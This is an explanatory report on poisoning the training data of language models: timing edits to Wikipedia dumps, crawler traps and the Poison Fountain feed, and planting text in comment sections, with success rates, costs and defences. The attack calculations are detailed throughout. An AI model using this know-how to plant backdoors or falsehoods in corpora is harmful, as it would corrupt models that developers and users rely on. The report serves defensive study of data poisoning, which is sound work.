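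When the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the paper for its 2024 conference, the reviewers complained that the attack works only on datasets without standard integrity checks, which are an old defence. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked these checks, and that three more had come out without hashes since they first published their findings.

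*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) released SHA-256 hashes with CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion images, and cited Carlini and colleagues' work as the reason.

LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023, after a Stanford researcher found that it included links to suspected child sexual abuse material. The replacement, Re-LAION-5B, has 5.5 billion entries and no new links. LAION had computed hashes of the images in early 2023 because of the poisoning study, so it could compare those hashes with lists from child-protection organisations and remove 2,236 matching links without opening any of the images (LAION, 2024).

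LAION says that its hashes also keep new images out when people download the dataset, but this works only for people who compare the hashes. LAION mentions MD5 and SHA-1, two older hash functions, whereas Carlini and colleagues report SHA-256. Researchers have shown how to create two files with the same MD5 hash, but they have to design both. The buyer of an expired domain would have to match an existing image, which is still impractical.

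### Link lists since 2024

Developers still use these lists heavily. Hong and colleagues report 2.2 million downloads of the DataComp datasets from Hugging Face, including half a million in October 2024. A mid-2026 copy of LAION's Hugging Face page for the safest English version of Re-LAION listed 4,269 downloads in the previous month. These figures count downloads of the lists, or of files from them, so they can't be compared with Carlini and colleagues' counts of people fetching the images.

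New datasets still build on the old ones. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) describes a subset of Re-LAION-5B with rewritten captions. In November 2024, LAION released another list, LAION-DISCO-12M, with links to 12 million YouTube samples for audio research. Buying expired domains wouldn't work against this list, because all its links lead to YouTube.

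*Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes an image collection whose maintainers store the pictures themselves instead of relying on links, partly because outsiders can change what a link leads to. They can do this because they chose pictures that they understand to be in the public domain. A maintainer who wants billions of ordinary web images can't limit the collection in this way.

The 2022 counts of expired domains in these datasets appear to be the latest available. Recent work instead measures how many links still lead to an image. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports that 76.1% of the 372 million DataComp links its downloader processed still worked.

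Most dead links probably lead to a file that someone has moved or deleted on a domain that is still registered, so an attacker could not take over most of the other 23.9%. About 12% of CC3M's images had disappeared by 2023, but only about 1% were on expired domains in 2022, and $1,000 would have bought domains hosting at least 0.08% of the images.

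## Wikipedia dumps and edits timed to them

A dataset that stores its own text can still copy a page while it contains planted content. Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, for example, and the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts the site, regularly publishes complete copies called dumps. A volunteer may remove a false sentence ten minutes after a stranger adds it, but if Wikimedia copies the article during those ten minutes, the sentence stays in that dump permanently, and in any corpus that developers build from it. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning poisoning, and their paper that dealt with expired domains also estimated how often it would work.

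### Why the copying time was predictable

Wikimedia began a dump of the English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of every month in 2022. Several programs ran at once, each copying a block of articles in order of ID number, and the whole job took nearly a day. A single dump therefore copied different articles at different times. It could include an evening edit to one article but miss an edit made to another that morning.

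This regularity let Carlini and colleagues estimate when a dump would reach a given article. Wikimedia published live statistics on each dump's progress, the programs worked at nearly the same speed every time, and the public edit history showed which edits earlier dumps had included and which they had just missed. Most predictions for the next dump were within about 30 minutes of the time the researchers later reconstructed. The reconstruction was itself uncertain by up to about half an hour, so they assumed an attacker could get within an hour of the true time on average.

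### How long bad edits last

Knowing the time to within an hour helps only if the edit survives that long. To find out how long edits survive, the researchers searched all edits to the English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022 for the comments that editors leave when they undo someone's work, then measured the time since the preceding edit.

| Time after the edit | Share of reverted edits still in place |
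|---|---|
| 5 minutes | about 50% |
| 30 minutes | about 35% |
| 1 hour | about 32% |
| 1 day | about 10% |

The table leaves out bad edits that nobody has noticed, so it understates how long the most durable ones last. It is also based on the assumption that editors were undoing the latest change, when some were removing an older one. On the other hand, editors revert honest mistakes and disputed changes as well as vandalism, and those may stay up longer than an obvious insult.

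Similarly, in an older analysis in The Signpost (2009), a newspaper that Wikipedia's editors write about the project, the median time to correct vandalism was four minutes, but some subtle vandalism lasted for months or years. Its author argued that an average is misleading because a few very long-lived edits dominate it.

Researchers at the University of Minnesota estimated a 0.37% chance that a typical page view would show a damaged article, according to a Wikipedia summary (2007). That figure gives popular articles more weight because more people view them. A dump copies every article once, including those that almost nobody reads, so the share of damaged articles in a dump could be quite different.

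### Where the 6.5% estimate comes from

An attacker who edits too early gives volunteers time to undo the change, and one who edits too late misses the dump. For a single article, the chance of success is:

P(in the dump) = P(edited before the copy) × P(not reverted before the copy)

Carlini and colleagues averaged this chance over the English Wikipedia's articles and found the safety margin that gave the highest average, 6.5%. If someone edited every article once, at the time the method recommended, at least 6.5% of the edits would end up in the dump. The figure is an average chance of success, not the share of articles that are vulnerable.

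About a third of reverted edits last more than an hour, but the estimate is lower than that, mainly because the researchers counted doubtful cases against the attacker. They treated an edit as too late if it came after the earliest moment at which the program could have copied the article, and they required it to survive until the latest such moment. They also allowed only one attempt per article, although a persistent vandal might try again.

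Other assumptions favour the attacker. The researchers chose the best safety margin with hindsight, which they consider a minor problem because an attacker could estimate it from older dumps. They also ignored limits on editing speed and bans on accounts and IP addresses, which they say would probably prevent anyone from poisoning 6.5% of the encyclopedia.

The estimate comes entirely from records of past edits. The researchers thought it would be unethical to vandalise Wikipedia for an experiment, so they did not test whether a timed edit would end up in a dump.

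### Smaller languages

The same analysis covered 35 other language editions, and 22 of them were easier to poison than the English one. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. A typical edition was therefore only slightly more exposed than the English one, though a few were much more exposed.

Carlini and colleagues mostly attribute the difference to timing. Copying a small edition takes less time, which leaves less room for error, and a small edition changes less between dumps, so the copying speed is steadier. Some larger editions, such as Spanish and Italian, were about as exposed as English. The very low estimates for Slovak and Slovenian are probably too low, because there were too few edits to determine the copying times precisely, and the researchers again made assumptions unfavorable to the attacker.

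The reversion results for other languages are rougher than those for English. The researchers searched each edition for words meaning "revert" or "undo", but none of them was an active Wikipedia contributor in any language. They also had to leave out German, Chinese and Czech because they couldn't get the dumps for the period.

A successful edit may also matter more in these languages, because less other text is available to train on. Google trained the multilingual version of BERT, its 2018 language model, only on the 104 largest Wikipedias. Developers of an Estonian or Swahili model can now use other web text too, but Wikipedia probably still makes up a larger share of their corpus than of an English one.

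### What stands in the way

Suppose somebody wanted to get 250 altered articles into one English dump, the number of documents that was enough for the gibberish backdoor. At a 6.5% success rate, this would take:

250 ÷ 0.065 ≈ 3,850 edits

An attacker would have to make the edits within the day or so that the dump took to run, averaging about 160 an hour. Wikipedia's rate limits would stop one account from editing anywhere near that fast, and a burst of similar changes from many new accounts would attract attention. Administrators can also restrict editing of a frequently vandalised article to established accounts.

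Bots remove much of the obvious vandalism before a person sees it. Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, studied four outages of ClueBot NG, one of the busiest bots, in the first half of 2011. Each lasted days or weeks, and bad edits stayed up almost twice as long. People reverted fewer of the edits made during the outages at first, but the bad edits were eventually removed. A similar outage would give someone considerably more time to get a bad edit into a dump before it was reverted.

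Wikimedia has since built Automoderator, which automatically reverts edits that a machine-learning model scores as likely to be bad. A plan on Phabricator, Wikimedia's public task tracker, proposes comparing the median time to revert vandalism before and after a Wikipedia edition starts using the tool. The plan defines vandalism as an edit by a newcomer that a different editor reverts within 12 hours. This definition is practical for measuring speed, but it excludes vandalism that lasts longer than 12 hours, which is the most likely to end up in a dump.

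Gibberish like that in Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents is among the easiest kinds of vandalism to spot in an encyclopedia article. A plausible wrong date in the biography of a minor politician might stay for years, but it would reach dump after dump without any timing, so knowing the schedule adds little. The same is true of links, such as the citations of the pro-Kremlin Pravda network that have appeared in some Wikipedia articles.

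Frontrunning is therefore most useful for text that volunteers would remove within hours but not within minutes. That is a fairly narrow category, and an attacker would need many such edits to plant a backdoor or measurably change a model's beliefs.

### How much Wikipedia counts in a corpus

Wikipedia used to make up a larger share of training data. It supplied more than 75% of the words in BERT's training set and 1.5% of the Pile, an open corpus from 2020. In Dolma 3, it accounts for about 0.067% of documents, not counting any Wikipedia pages from Common Crawl. The Signpost (2025) suggests that developers may get Wikipedia's text more often from larger datasets of that kind than from the dumps.

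Some developers have repeated Wikipedia in their training data to give it more weight. According to OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, Wikipedia was about 0.6% of the text OpenAI collected but 3% of what the model trained on. Training covered Wikipedia more than three times on average but used less than half of the Common Crawl text. An altered article in that Wikipedia dump would have been repeated several times in training. The Olmo team repeated high-scoring web pages but left Wikipedia as a tiny part of the mix.

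Poisoned documents can plant a backdoor even if they are a small share of the data, because success depends roughly on their number. About 2.6 million documents in Dolma 3 come from Wikipedia, and 250 of those would be one in ten thousand. The attacker's edits would also have to be in the dump that the developer uses. Nobody outside the Olmo team could have known in March 2023 that Olmo 3 would use that month's copy. If a developer were equally likely to use any of the 24 dumps from a given year, a single timed edit with a 6.5% chance of getting into its target dump would have about a 0.27% chance (0.065 ÷ 24) of reaching the model.

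Wikipedia can influence a corpus indirectly if a developer uses it as the example of good writing for a quality filter. This gives a vandal very little power, because the filter's classifier learns general patterns from a great many articles, and altering a few hundred would hardly change it. Developers also have less reason to use Wikipedia this way because it did worse than other examples of good text in Li and colleagues' comparison.

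### Random order and a waiting period

Carlini and colleagues suggested two changes to the dumps. Wikimedia could copy the articles in random order, so that an attacker would know the day but not the hour. If a bad edit lasts for an average time Δ and the dump takes time T, the share of articles this protects is:

1 − Δ / T

With the paper's average of 2.5 hours to revert an edit and a dump lasting 24 hours, a random order would catch about 89.5% of malicious edits. This looks slightly optimistic, because about a tenth of the reverted edits in the paper's data lasted longer than a day. A random order would catch none of those, and it would miss some shorter-lived edits too.

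The remaining 10.5% is higher than the 6.5% success rate the paper estimates for the attack without any defence. The difference doesn't mean that a random order would help the attacker, because 6.5% is a deliberately low estimate and 10.5% is a rough average. But the paper's figures don't show how much a random order would reduce the attack's success rate.

The other proposal is for Wikimedia to copy each article, wait, and then apply only the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime, since an attacker could otherwise use the wait to delete good text. Extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%, leaving a fifth as many in the dump.

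The waiting period is the better defence because it doesn't depend on keeping the schedule secret, and it also removes ordinary vandalism present when the program arrives. It makes the dump a day older, which hardly matters when training takes several months. Neither change would stop a false statement that editors fail to recognise, and both would work less well on neglected articles or in languages with few moderators.

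### What Wikimedia changed

The researchers told Wikimedia about the attack before publishing, and its staff acknowledged the vulnerability. Wikimedia has since rebuilt its dump process, but its engineers describe the project as a way to make dumps more reliable and cheaper to produce, not as a defence against poisoning.

The old programs went through the articles one after another. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Dumps 2.0 Phase I* describes a new design in which a stream of page changes feeds a set of large tables, and another program writes the export files from those tables. By 2025, Wikimedia had a table, updated daily, with the current version of every page on all its wikis, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1*.

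The stream can miss changes. If it missed the edit that removed some vandalism, an export could still contain the vandalised version even though the live article had been corrected. Wikimedia's engineers planned for such gaps with a job that periodically compares the tables with copies of the main database and fills in the missing revisions, according to another task on Wikimedia Phabricator.

In January 2026, Wikimedia decided to publish the new exports and cut the schedule to one dump a month. The dump due on 20 January never started, and one user complained that the unannounced change had broken their workflow. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an engineer agreed that Wikimedia should have announced the change first. Wikimedia has deprecated the old files containing the full text of all pages, but it still makes the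 old articles file that many tools rely on and has no plans to remove it.

The monthly schedule halves the number of dumps an attacker could target, but makes each one more likely to be the copy a developer uses. The effect of the new tables is harder to judge, since nobody appears to have repeated the 2022 measurements on the new system. If every article in an export comes from the same daily update, the hour-by-hour predictions from 2022 no longer apply, and an attacker would instead need to know when that update closed. The old articles file may still behave as it did in 2022.

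### How developers get the text in 2026

Developers can still download the monthly exports directly, though Wikimedia now limits each IP address to three connections at a time and may block people who evade its download rules. Others use a version that has already been cleaned. omarkamali's *Wikipedia Monthly*, a collection on Hugging Face, offers the dumps as ready-to-use text in 342 languages, with 56.3 million articles in the January 2026 edition. The Common Pile, an eight-terabyte corpus of openly licensed text for pretraining, includes encyclopedias among its 30 sources. A bad edit in a dump that one of these collections uses would reach everyone who downloads that version.

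The foundation's commercial service, Wikimedia Enterprise, lets customers request a copy whenever they want, fetch the latest version of a single article, or receive every change as it happens. It also publishes a dataset in two languages on Hugging Face. In June 2026 it raised the limit on free single-article requests from 5,000 to 50,000 a month, according to Wikimedia's *Tech News 2026* (2026).

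A private download schedule makes frontrunning much harder, because the attacker doesn't know when the developer will fetch an article. But a developer who fetches the latest version gets whatever is on the page at that moment, including vandalism that is two minutes old. Receiving the stream of changes helps because the later correction arrives too, unless the developer freezes the corpus before then.

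According to its documentation, Wikimedia Enterprise added revert-risk data to its responses for Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of facts, in April 2026. These data estimate how likely editors are to undo a change, so a developer could leave out high-risk changes or use an earlier version of the entry.

Developers can also create their own waiting period, even if Wikimedia never adds one. The new exports include each page's revision history, so a program could choose the latest version of each article that stayed up for at least a day. Developers who can't store the full history could compare two monthly dumps and drop passages from the first that are missing from the second. This would discard some legitimate text that editors had only rewritten, but losing a little of Wikipedia would have almost no effect on a corpus of several trillion tokens.

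## What happened to the output of crawler traps and Poison Fountain

Carlini and colleagues could only estimate how often planted text would reach a Wikipedia dump. Some people who object to AI companies collecting their work use tools that publish meaningless or false text for crawlers to find. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tracked the output of these tools from live websites into Common Crawl and then into FineWeb. Common Crawl had stored 564 distinct generated documents in six months from sites that people had disclosed on Reddit. The team found one generated page in the part of FineWeb that it searched.

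### Two crawler traps and a poison feed

A pseudonymous programmer released Nepenthes in January 2025 to waste the time and computing power of crawlers that collect AI training data, according to 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots*. The program gives crawlers an endless series of generated pages, each full of links to more generated pages. OSnews adds that it responds slowly on purpose and always returns the same page for a given address, so the maze looks like a collection of ordinary stored files.

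A site owner can have Nepenthes fill these pages with text from a Markov chain, a program that picks each word based on which words followed the preceding ones in a sample text. Neighbouring words usually fit together, but the passage as a whole means nothing.

Iocaine is modelled on Nepenthes. According to *iocaine 2.0.0*, the program's documentation, the site's server sends generated pages to AI crawlers and normal pages to everyone else. Iocaine doesn't try to slow the crawlers down. The generated pages contain titles, strings of words and links, but no article text.

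Poison Fountain, which became public around the start of 2026, is meant to damage the models themselves. Site owners forward crawler requests to the project's server, which generates new text or code for each one. Most of the text looks like technical documentation, and a little looks like news. One item reports on a baseball game played by the nonexistent "Fort Worth Astros". One program has an inverted condition, so it saves an empty value whenever there is something to save.

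Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, reported that five people were involved in Poison Fountain and that Anthropic's research on small numbers of poisoned documents had inspired them. Futurism reported that the members work for major US AI companies. Both sites were relaying an article in The Register, and Futurism attributes the claim about employers to The Register's source, so that claim comes from one person.

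The research that inspired Poison Fountain doesn't fit it very well. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment all trained the model to give the same response to the same trigger, whereas Poison Fountain's errors vary from one document to the next. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues collected 2,000 of its responses in August 2026, and every error they confirmed by hand appeared only once in the collection. Without repeated errors, the project can only hope to make a model worse in general, and that effect depends on the poisoned share of the corpus.

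Three members of the team checked 322 documents from Poison Fountain for invented functions, misuse of real ones, false statements and broken logic. They found at least one such error in 109 of the 164 code files (66.5%) and in 110 of the 158 texts (69.6%). The three agreed closely with one another. They did not check ordinary web pages and programs, which also contain mistakes, so there is no error rate to compare these figures with.

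### How readily crawlers take the bait

Commercial crawlers fetch generated pages in very large numbers. *Feeding the Crawlers* (Silvers, 2026), a slide presentation, describes an invented company's website that could generate a practically unlimited number of pages and let every crawler in. In five months the site served a billion requests for about 969 million different addresses. Silvers attributes 248 million requests to Alibaba, 151 million to OpenAI's GPTBot, 97 million to Tencent and 63 million to Anthropic's ClaudeBot.

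OpenAI's search crawler made only 170,000 requests, so nearly all of the company's traffic came from the crawler that collects possible training data. But a developer can fetch a page and then discard it, so Silvers's counts don't reveal what any company kept.

A small experiment by the CISPA team helps explain such numbers. They ran their own crawler on a website of real text and on a local copy of Iocaine, with the same number of links per page. The crawler finished the real site after 395 requests. In Iocaine, it found an average of 4.37 new addresses per request, and 5,053 were still in its queue when the researchers stopped it at 1,500 requests. A crawler leaves such a site only if its operator has set a limit, as Common Crawl does with its page budget.

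### What Common Crawl stored

Commercial operators don't publish the pages they store, so Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched Common Crawl. They began with 173 candidate addresses from Reddit, many from a forum that Poison Fountain's developer runs there. They kept the eight that people had disclosed as serving generated content to the public. Then they downloaded every page Common Crawl had archived from those eight and counted only pages that contained a tool's output.

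| Site | Captures, January to June 2026 | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Nepenthes maze | 511 | 495 |
| A blogger's self-built trap, also using a Markov chain | 179 | 55 |
| Poison Fountain feed | 14 | 14 |
| The other five | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 704 | 564 |

Six crawls of about two billion pages each contain roughly 12 billion captures, so these 704 were about one in 17 million.

The other five sites failed for fairly ordinary reasons. One blocked AI crawlers, and another used scripts to build its pages in the visitor's browser, so Common Crawl stored the pages without their content. A third returned only a "too many requests" error to the crawler. The fourth served ordinary blog posts. The last was a Poison Fountain installation that someone other than the developer had set up, and Common Crawl has no record of it.

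All three sites with captures belonged to the people who had built the tools. Those sites probably attract more links than most because news articles and forum threads link to them, and links raise a site in Common Crawl's ranking. An ordinary site owner who installs one of these tools would probably get fewer captures.

The Reddit search also missed the largest source. Common Crawl had 4,353 distinct documents of generated text from two sites that Iocaine's developer runs, nearly eight times as many as from the eight disclosed sites combined. The researchers left the two sites out of their table because no post in their data mentioned them. The total from disclosed sites therefore understates how much generated text is in the archive, although most of the extra text is of a kind that later filters remove almost completely.

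How many pages remain after deduplication depends on how the tool generates them. The blogger's trap served a small set of pages under many addresses, including one page under 13, so its 179 captures were reduced to 55 documents. The other two sites lost only 16 of their 525 captures, because Nepenthes generates different text for each address and Poison Fountain generates different text for each request.

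### What the public pipelines kept

The team then rebuilt the filtering pipelines of FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-Baseline from their published descriptions. They ran about a thousand of Poison Fountain's texts through each pipeline, along with 2,000 Iocaine pages, 4,000 Nepenthes pages and, for comparison, 1,904 unfiltered responses from Common Crawl. They also included 2,000 pieces of genuine technical documentation, because most of Poison Fountain's text imitates it. The Nepenthes row covers pages generated from a sample of web text.

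| Material | Kept by FineWeb | Kept by C4 | Kept by DCLM-Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Nepenthes | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |

Two of the three pipelines kept a larger share of the poison than of real web pages, mainly because all three discard pages that aren't in English and only 28.1% of the raw pages were in English. Among raw pages that passed the language filter, FineWeb kept 33.2% and C4 kept 46.8%. FineWeb kept a much smaller share of Poison Fountain's text than of these English pages, and C4 kept about the same share of both.

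DCLM-Baseline's figures say little either way, because the pipeline rejects nearly everything. It kept only 1.2% of a sample taken from FineWeb itself.

None of the pipelines rejected Poison Fountain's text for being false. One rule about the text's form accounted for 97.2% of the removals, and it removed genuine documentation even more often than Poison Fountain's text. Of the 158 texts the researchers had checked by hand, FineWeb kept 27, and 23 of those contained errors. That share is higher than before filtering, but with so few texts the increase could be chance.

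Learned quality classifiers were no better at distinguishing Poison Fountain's text from real pages. When the team applied DCLM-Baseline's classifier without the earlier steps, 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text passed its threshold, compared with 11.2% of real English pages. The classifier behind FineWeb-Edu also gave Poison Fountain a slightly higher average grade than FineWeb's own pages, 1.21 against 1.14. Both averages are far below the 3 that FineWeb-Edu requires, so a typical document of either kind would have failed.

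The blogger's trap gives the clearest evidence that format mattered more than meaning. It served the same sort of grammatical-looking gibberish as Nepenthes, but happened to present it in a layout that the rules accept. FineWeb's pipeline kept 69.1% of the trap's archived pages and C4's kept 63.6%, compared with 3.0% and 6.1% of the archived Nepenthes pages. The 69.1% figure is imprecise because there were only 55 distinct pages, but even its lower bound of 56% is far above the rate for Nepenthes.

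### Code that looks like code

Poison Fountain's programs passed filtering much more easily than its prose. The researchers tested them on the pipeline for StarCoder2, an open code-writing model trained on files from GitHub. The pipeline kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's files, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub files. After filtering, 65.2% of the hand-checked files that remained were defective, almost the same share as before.

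Simple automatic checks wouldn't have helped much. Nearly all the poisoned files (99.7%) could be parsed as code. A check for references to outside software that doesn't exist would have flagged 3.0% of them, but 10.0% of the files in The Stack, a public collection of real source code.

However, the 93.6% figure makes the large assumption that Poison Fountain's code would reach StarCoder2's pipeline. StarCoder2's developers did not get their code from web pages, so a program shown to a crawler would enter that pipeline only if somebody first put it in a public repository. At least one tool exists for doing so, but the researchers did not measure whether anyone uses it on a scale that matters, or whether GitHub removes the results. Common Crawl's 14 captures from the feed included ten code documents. All ten passed StarCoder2's filters when the researchers tested them, but in practice they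 would have gone to a text pipeline.

The filters also failed to detect poison that researchers already knew to be effective. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues took three published sets of poisoned examples, designed to plant backdoors in a film-review classifier, a code-completion model and a chatbot, and compared each with its clean original. The pass rates of the poisoned and clean versions differed by at most 6.4 percentage points, and in some tests the poisoned version passed more often.

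### The one page in FineWeb

The public release of FineWeb offers a check on the rebuilt pipelines because it was produced by the real one. It covers crawls up to June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed, so of the three sites only the Nepenthes maze could be in it. Common Crawl had captured 53 of the maze's pages in four crawls that year. The team searched the more than 443 million FineWeb documents that came from two of those crawls, which held 36 of the captures, and found one maze page.

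The page is easy to recognise as Markov chain output. One sentence places the Red Sox and the Dutch "largely outside of the population of Las Vegas". FineWeb's language filter nevertheless classified the page as English with 0.985 confidence. The page's timestamp matches the Common Crawl capture to the second, which shows that the page in the corpus came from that visit to the maze.

One page is about what the team's rebuilt pipeline predicts, using the survival rate it measured on archived maze pages from 2026:

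36 captures × 3.0% ≈ 1.1 pages

The agreement is reassuring but not a strict test. If the true rate were 3%, the researchers would have found no pages about a third of the time. The result mainly rules out much higher rates, such as the 69.1% for the blogger's trap, at which they would have found about 25 pages.

Graf and colleagues multiply separate estimates, so following the same pages from the website to the corpus is also a useful check on their method. By the same arithmetic, the four Poison Fountain captures that were text, out of 14, would leave about half a document at FineWeb's rate of 13.0%.

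Nobody trained a model on any of this material, so its effect is unknown. The study also covers only public pipelines. A company's private pipeline may have stricter filters, or may keep pages that FineWeb would reject. The company's crawler may also have collected far more from these sites than Common Crawl did.

### How a developer could keep it out

Searching a corpus for known Poison Fountain output doesn't work, because the errors don't repeat and the passages that do repeat are genuine, such as licence texts copied from real software. Language models can't yet find the errors reliably either. The researchers gave six models the same instructions as the human checkers, and the best model's agreement score with the human verdicts was 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The human checkers scored 0.92 among themselves.

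Checking where the text came from is much easier. People had announced all three captured sites in public posts, so a developer who reads those forums could add the addresses to the blocklists that pipelines already have. A blocklist would miss a tool that somebody runs on an ordinary site without announcing it, because the forwarded text appears under that site's own address, mixed in with its genuine pages.

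### How widely people use Poison Fountain

Nobody appears to have independently counted the websites that forward crawlers to Poison Fountain. The Reddit data suggest that the project is small and has one very active member. The developer started the project's forum in February 2026 and had announced 11 new versions of the generator by June. They wrote 53.6% of the posts whose author was known and 22.9% of the comments. The forum alone had 306 threads. The CISPA team classified a smaller set of 45 threads about Poison Fountain in more detail, and about a quarter of those included a claim that somebody had deployed it.

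Other people have built software around the feed. *Discourse Poison Fountain* is an add-on for the forum software Discourse, and its makers are not affiliated with the project. It stores a set of poisoned entries and links to them from generated pages. By default, it also lists those pages as off limits in the forum's robots.txt, so crawlers that obey the file don't fetch them.

With that default, the add-on would deliver poison only to crawlers that ignore robots.txt. Common Crawl's crawler obeys the file, so a forum with the standard settings would add no poison to Common Crawl or to the open corpora that developers build from it.

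## The odds for text planted in comments and advertisements

Poison Fountain reaches crawlers only through website owners who agree to serve its output, but someone can post in a public comment section without the owner's cooperation. Graf and colleagues estimated that text planted in comments would end up in a pretraining corpus for about 0.13% of the pages an attacker tries.

The HALFLIFE method multiplies the chances that a page accepts outside text, that a crawl captures the text, and that the filters keep the page. The researchers measured these chances on real pages from Common Crawl but only simulated the planting, because posting on live websites could have harmed the sites or their users.

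### From a comment section to the corpus

The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl for traces of comment software and found comments on 3.4% of them. In stored copies of such pages, they replaced an existing comment with a planted one, a question and answer averaging 37.5 words. They then extracted the text with resiliparse, the program the Olmo team used for Dolma 3. The extracted text still contained the planted comment 71.9% of the time.

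That rate depends on the extraction program. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, ran the DCLM-Baseline filters on the output of three programs and found that only 39% of the pages that passed did so with more than one program. Of these, jusText looks mainly for full English sentences, whereas trafilatura also tries to keep lists, tables and comments. A planted comment might therefore do better in FineWeb, which uses trafilatura, than in a corpus made with jusText. They also suggest combining the pages that pass with each program, which gave them up to 71% more text and would give a page with a planted comment three chances to pass instead of one.

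Graf and colleagues put the extracted pages through Dolma 3's filters. The rules on addresses, length and repetition passed 28.8% of them, the English filters passed 40.4% of the remainder, and the quality classifier passed 47.1% of what was left:

P(not filtered) = 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 0.055

P(included) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The paper's introduction gives 0.15% instead, without explaining the difference. An attacker who wanted 250 documents in the corpus would have to try about 167,000 pages at that rate, or about 186,000 at the product above.

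Most of those attempts would fail because the pages have no comment section. The attacker would post about 6,300 comments. About 4,500 would survive extraction, and 250 of those would pass the filters.

The 5.5% survival rate is close to that of ordinary web pages, about 5% of which passed the comparable steps for Dolma 3, not counting deduplication. Dolma 3's filters score the whole page, and a 38-word comment is a small part of most pages. When the researchers left the original comments in place, 7.2% of the pages passed, a difference they did not consider significant.

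This also explains why rewording the comment helped little. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write false claims as comments and revise them over several rounds, using feedback on which earlier versions had survived, but survival did not rise significantly. A comment could still pass despite being false, and one that passed every filter contained the claim that gravity doesn't exist in Australia.

Deduplication had no effect on the planted pages. Suppose the same 38-word comment appears under two unrelated articles of 500 words. By the measure that Penedo and colleagues used for FineWeb, each page has 534 sequences of five consecutive words, and the pages share only the comment's 34:

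s = 34 / (534 + 534 − 34) ≈ 0.03

FineWeb's method looks for pages that are at least 75% similar, so it would almost never match these two pages. However, Graf and colleagues tested only whole-document deduplication. The Olmo team also deleted long passages that recur across the corpus, and the test doesn't show whether that step would have caught many copies of one comment.

Graf and colleagues note that 0.13% of documents is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3 (0.067%). But 0.13% is the chance for each page tried. To reach that share, an attacker would have to post under every page that has comments, about 73 million pages in a crawl the size of October 2026's. The comparison shows how much of the web is open to this kind of planting, but a real campaign would reach only a small part of it.

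### How many comment sections accept strangers

The 3.4% counts pages that have comments, including those where the discussion closed years ago or where only registered users can post. An appendix table in the same paper lists 372,883 pages with comments and counts 84,429 of them, or 22.6%, where a visitor can post without creating an account. With that share included, the estimate becomes:

P(included) = 0.034 × 0.226 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

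Getting 250 documents into the corpus would then take about 820,000 attempts. The number of comments posted would still be about 6,300, because the additional attempts are all on closed pages. Software can easily check pages for an open form, so the correction adds less work than the increase in attempts would imply. Graf and colleagues roughly estimate that 250 documents would take 100,000 to 1 million pages, a range that includes the totals with and without the correction.

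The 22.6% is uncertain. The table lists twice as many pages with comments as there were pages of any kind in the scan that produced the 3.4%, so the two figures must come from different counts, which the paper does not reconcile. The table covers 100 of the roughly 100,000 archive files in a monthly Common Crawl, so those 100 should hold about two million pages. If the table covers all two million, pages with open forms make up about 4% of the web archive, and the original 0.13% needs no correction. A reasonable range for planting 250 documents is therefore 190,000 to 820,000 attempts, assuming every comment appears and stays up.

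Many planted comments would not be published, because sites use spam filters, limit how fast one visitor can post, or hold a newcomer's first comment until a moderator approves it. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that they can't see such protections in a page's stored code, so their figure may be too high. They did post test comments without an account on local copies of WordPress, the most common comment platform in their data, but those copies had default settings and no moderator.

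The crawler also has to return while the comment is up. The researchers sampled pages that Common Crawl had already stored, and its crawler returns less often to pages that rarely change, such as most old blog posts. If moderation and timing together let one comment in ten through, the attacker would need about 63,000 comments for 250 documents, and between 1.9 and 8.2 million attempts.

Other factors favour the attacker. The estimate applies to pages chosen at random, and someone who chose sites carefully could do better, although nobody has measured by how much. A comment that stays up for years may be in many snapshots, each giving it another chance to enter the corpus. The English filters, which removed about 60% of the pages that reached them, would not protect a developer who collects text in other languages. Graf and colleagues are particularly concerned about languages with little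 text online, where a campaign of the same size would make up a larger share of the corpus.

### How much text the comments would add

The target of 250 comes from Souly and colleagues, whose poisoned documents were much longer than a comment. A comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens, at the usual four tokens for every three English words. So 250 comments contain about 12,500 tokens, or 3% of the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used. Whether such short documents could plant the same backdoor is unknown. If the total amount of poisoned text matters as well as the number of documents, the attacker would need up to 8,400 comments.

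A comment section is a better place for a claim about a company or a product than for gibberish, which any moderator would delete. For that purpose, Graf and colleagues' own training runs give a more suitable target. The lowest dose they gave their 1.3-billion-parameter model was 0.001% of about 52 billion tokens:

52,000,000,000 × 0.00001 = 520,000 tokens

520,000 ÷ 50 = 10,400 comments

The table shows how many comments an attacker would need to post, and how many pages they would need to try, to reach these targets. The lower figure for pages applies if every page with comments accepts a new one, and the higher figure applies if 22.6% do. Both apply only if no moderator removes anything.

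| Target | Comments in the corpus | Comments posted | Pages tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 documents | 250 | 6,300 | 190,000 to 820,000 |
| As many tokens as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents | 8,400 | 210,000 | 6 to 28 million |
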